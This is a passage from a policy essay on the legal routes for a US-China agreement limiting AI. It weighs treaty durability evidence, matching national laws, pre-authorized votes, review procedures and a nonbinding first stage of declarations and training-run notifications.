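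One reason for the strictness is an estimate, cited by Scher and colleagues, that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations today with one eighty-first of the computing in four years, which is close to the draft's lower threshold. A cap written into a statute would soon be too loose unless Congress kept lowering it or let another body adjust it. The draft therefore restricts research into better methods and lets its technical body change thresholds for 30 days in an emergency, after which the council must approve the change.

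They concede that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and that the political will for it does not exist. They also expect that, in practice, several agreements would cover its parts. That would suit American law, because a president could begin with the parts that need no vote.

### Do treaties last longer?

The extra votes for a treaty might be worth seeking if treaties last longer than other agreements. Julian Nyarko tested this in a 2019 study of American agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012. He recorded when each one disappeared from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list. His data contain 6,148 agreements from 1980 to 2000, about twice as many as Oona Hathaway counted for the same years. He used survival-time analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live after different treatments.

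Nyarko found that treaties were less likely than executive agreements to drop off the list in any given year. In a published reply, Koremenos (2019) notes that this result held after he controlled for other influences on durability, such as which president was in office. She also points out that he used the time an agreement stayed on the list as a proxy for its durability.

That proxy is flawed because an agreement can leave the list after doing its job. A five-year freeze that both sides honored, like Nixon's missile agreement, would score worse than a permanent treaty that both sides ignored. Presidents also choose the legal form, and if they send the Senate mainly agreements that already have wide support, that support may explain both the 67 votes and why the agreements last. A president who won 67 votes by making concessions might not get an agreement that lasts as long.

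The study offers less guidance on agreements between rivals, because most American agreements are routine arrangements with friendly countries. Its data end in 2012, before Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, both of which the Senate had approved. It also did not cover political commitments, the form of every AI understanding so far with Xi Jinping. The study gives a president some reason to prefer a treaty when the votes are available, but no reason to expect that a treaty with China would survive a successor determined to leave.

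### Designs that need fewer votes

**Matching national laws.** The two countries could each pass their own limits without signing an agreement. Congress would need to pass only an ordinary law, no senator would have to vote for a deal with Beijing, and a later president could not cancel the law by giving notice. Section 2573 would not prevent this, because Congress would have acted and the United States would have no obligation to China.

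Congress could make the American rules depend on Chinese conduct. They might take effect when the president certified that China had comparable rules in force, and lapse if he could no longer certify this. In 1892, the Supreme Court upheld a similarly conditional tariff law, which let the president end duty-free entry for certain goods from countries that taxed American exports unfairly.

Matching laws would work best for an agreement on testing. They give neither country a right to inspect the other, and China's leaders can change or ignore a law more easily than an American president can. Secret cheating would be most dangerous under a cap, and Congress would have to rely on intelligence agencies alone to detect it. A president who opposed the agreement could also refuse to certify China's compliance, or stop enforcing the law, as Trump did with the TikTok ban.

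**Approval in advance.** Congress has long passed laws that authorize trade negotiations, then others that approve and carry out the results, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* describes. The authorization that expired in 2021 set goals for the negotiators and promised a prompt vote without amendments or a filibuster. A similar law for AI would let a simple majority of senators approve the final text, and Chinese negotiators would know that Congress could not rewrite it.

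The authorizing law would itself usually need 60 votes. Senators who distrust Trump's dealings with Xi would hesitate to give up the power to amend, although they could limit the authority to testing or require that chip controls stay in place. The guaranteed vote is also only a procedural rule, which either house can change. In 2008 the House suspended the deadline for voting on a trade agreement with Colombia.

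**Review without a vote.** Congress could instead let AI agreements take effect unless it passed a law against them, as it does with nuclear cooperation agreements under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Once the procedure existed, 34 senators could protect an agreement by sustaining the president's veto of such a law. The AI OVERWATCH Act would use a similar review for chip licenses, so Congress is at least familiar with the idea.

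This design suits agreements that allow or exchange something. An agreement to share testing methods could easily go through such a review. A cap on training could do so only if the original law also gave an agency power to limit training. Congress would then be giving presidents control over a huge industry and keeping only a check that they could veto. Senators who complained that the Iran review reversed the treaty rule would have a stronger case against such a law.

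**A nonbinding start.** Scher and colleagues outline a route to their own treaty that begins with nonbinding steps. The presidents would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The governments would then exchange yearly confidential reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other before large training runs. Next, they would negotiate a cap and test ways to check how chips are being used before concluding a formal agreement.

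Much of the first stage needs no vote, and experience with the reports could give senators more to judge than China's promises. The second stage would already run into the limits of American law, because the government cannot warn China about a training run it does not know about. Biden's order under the Defense Production Act obtained such information, but Trump revoked it. A president could restore the requirement by order, and a successor could revoke it again. A short reporting law would be more secure and would require much less of Congress than a cap.
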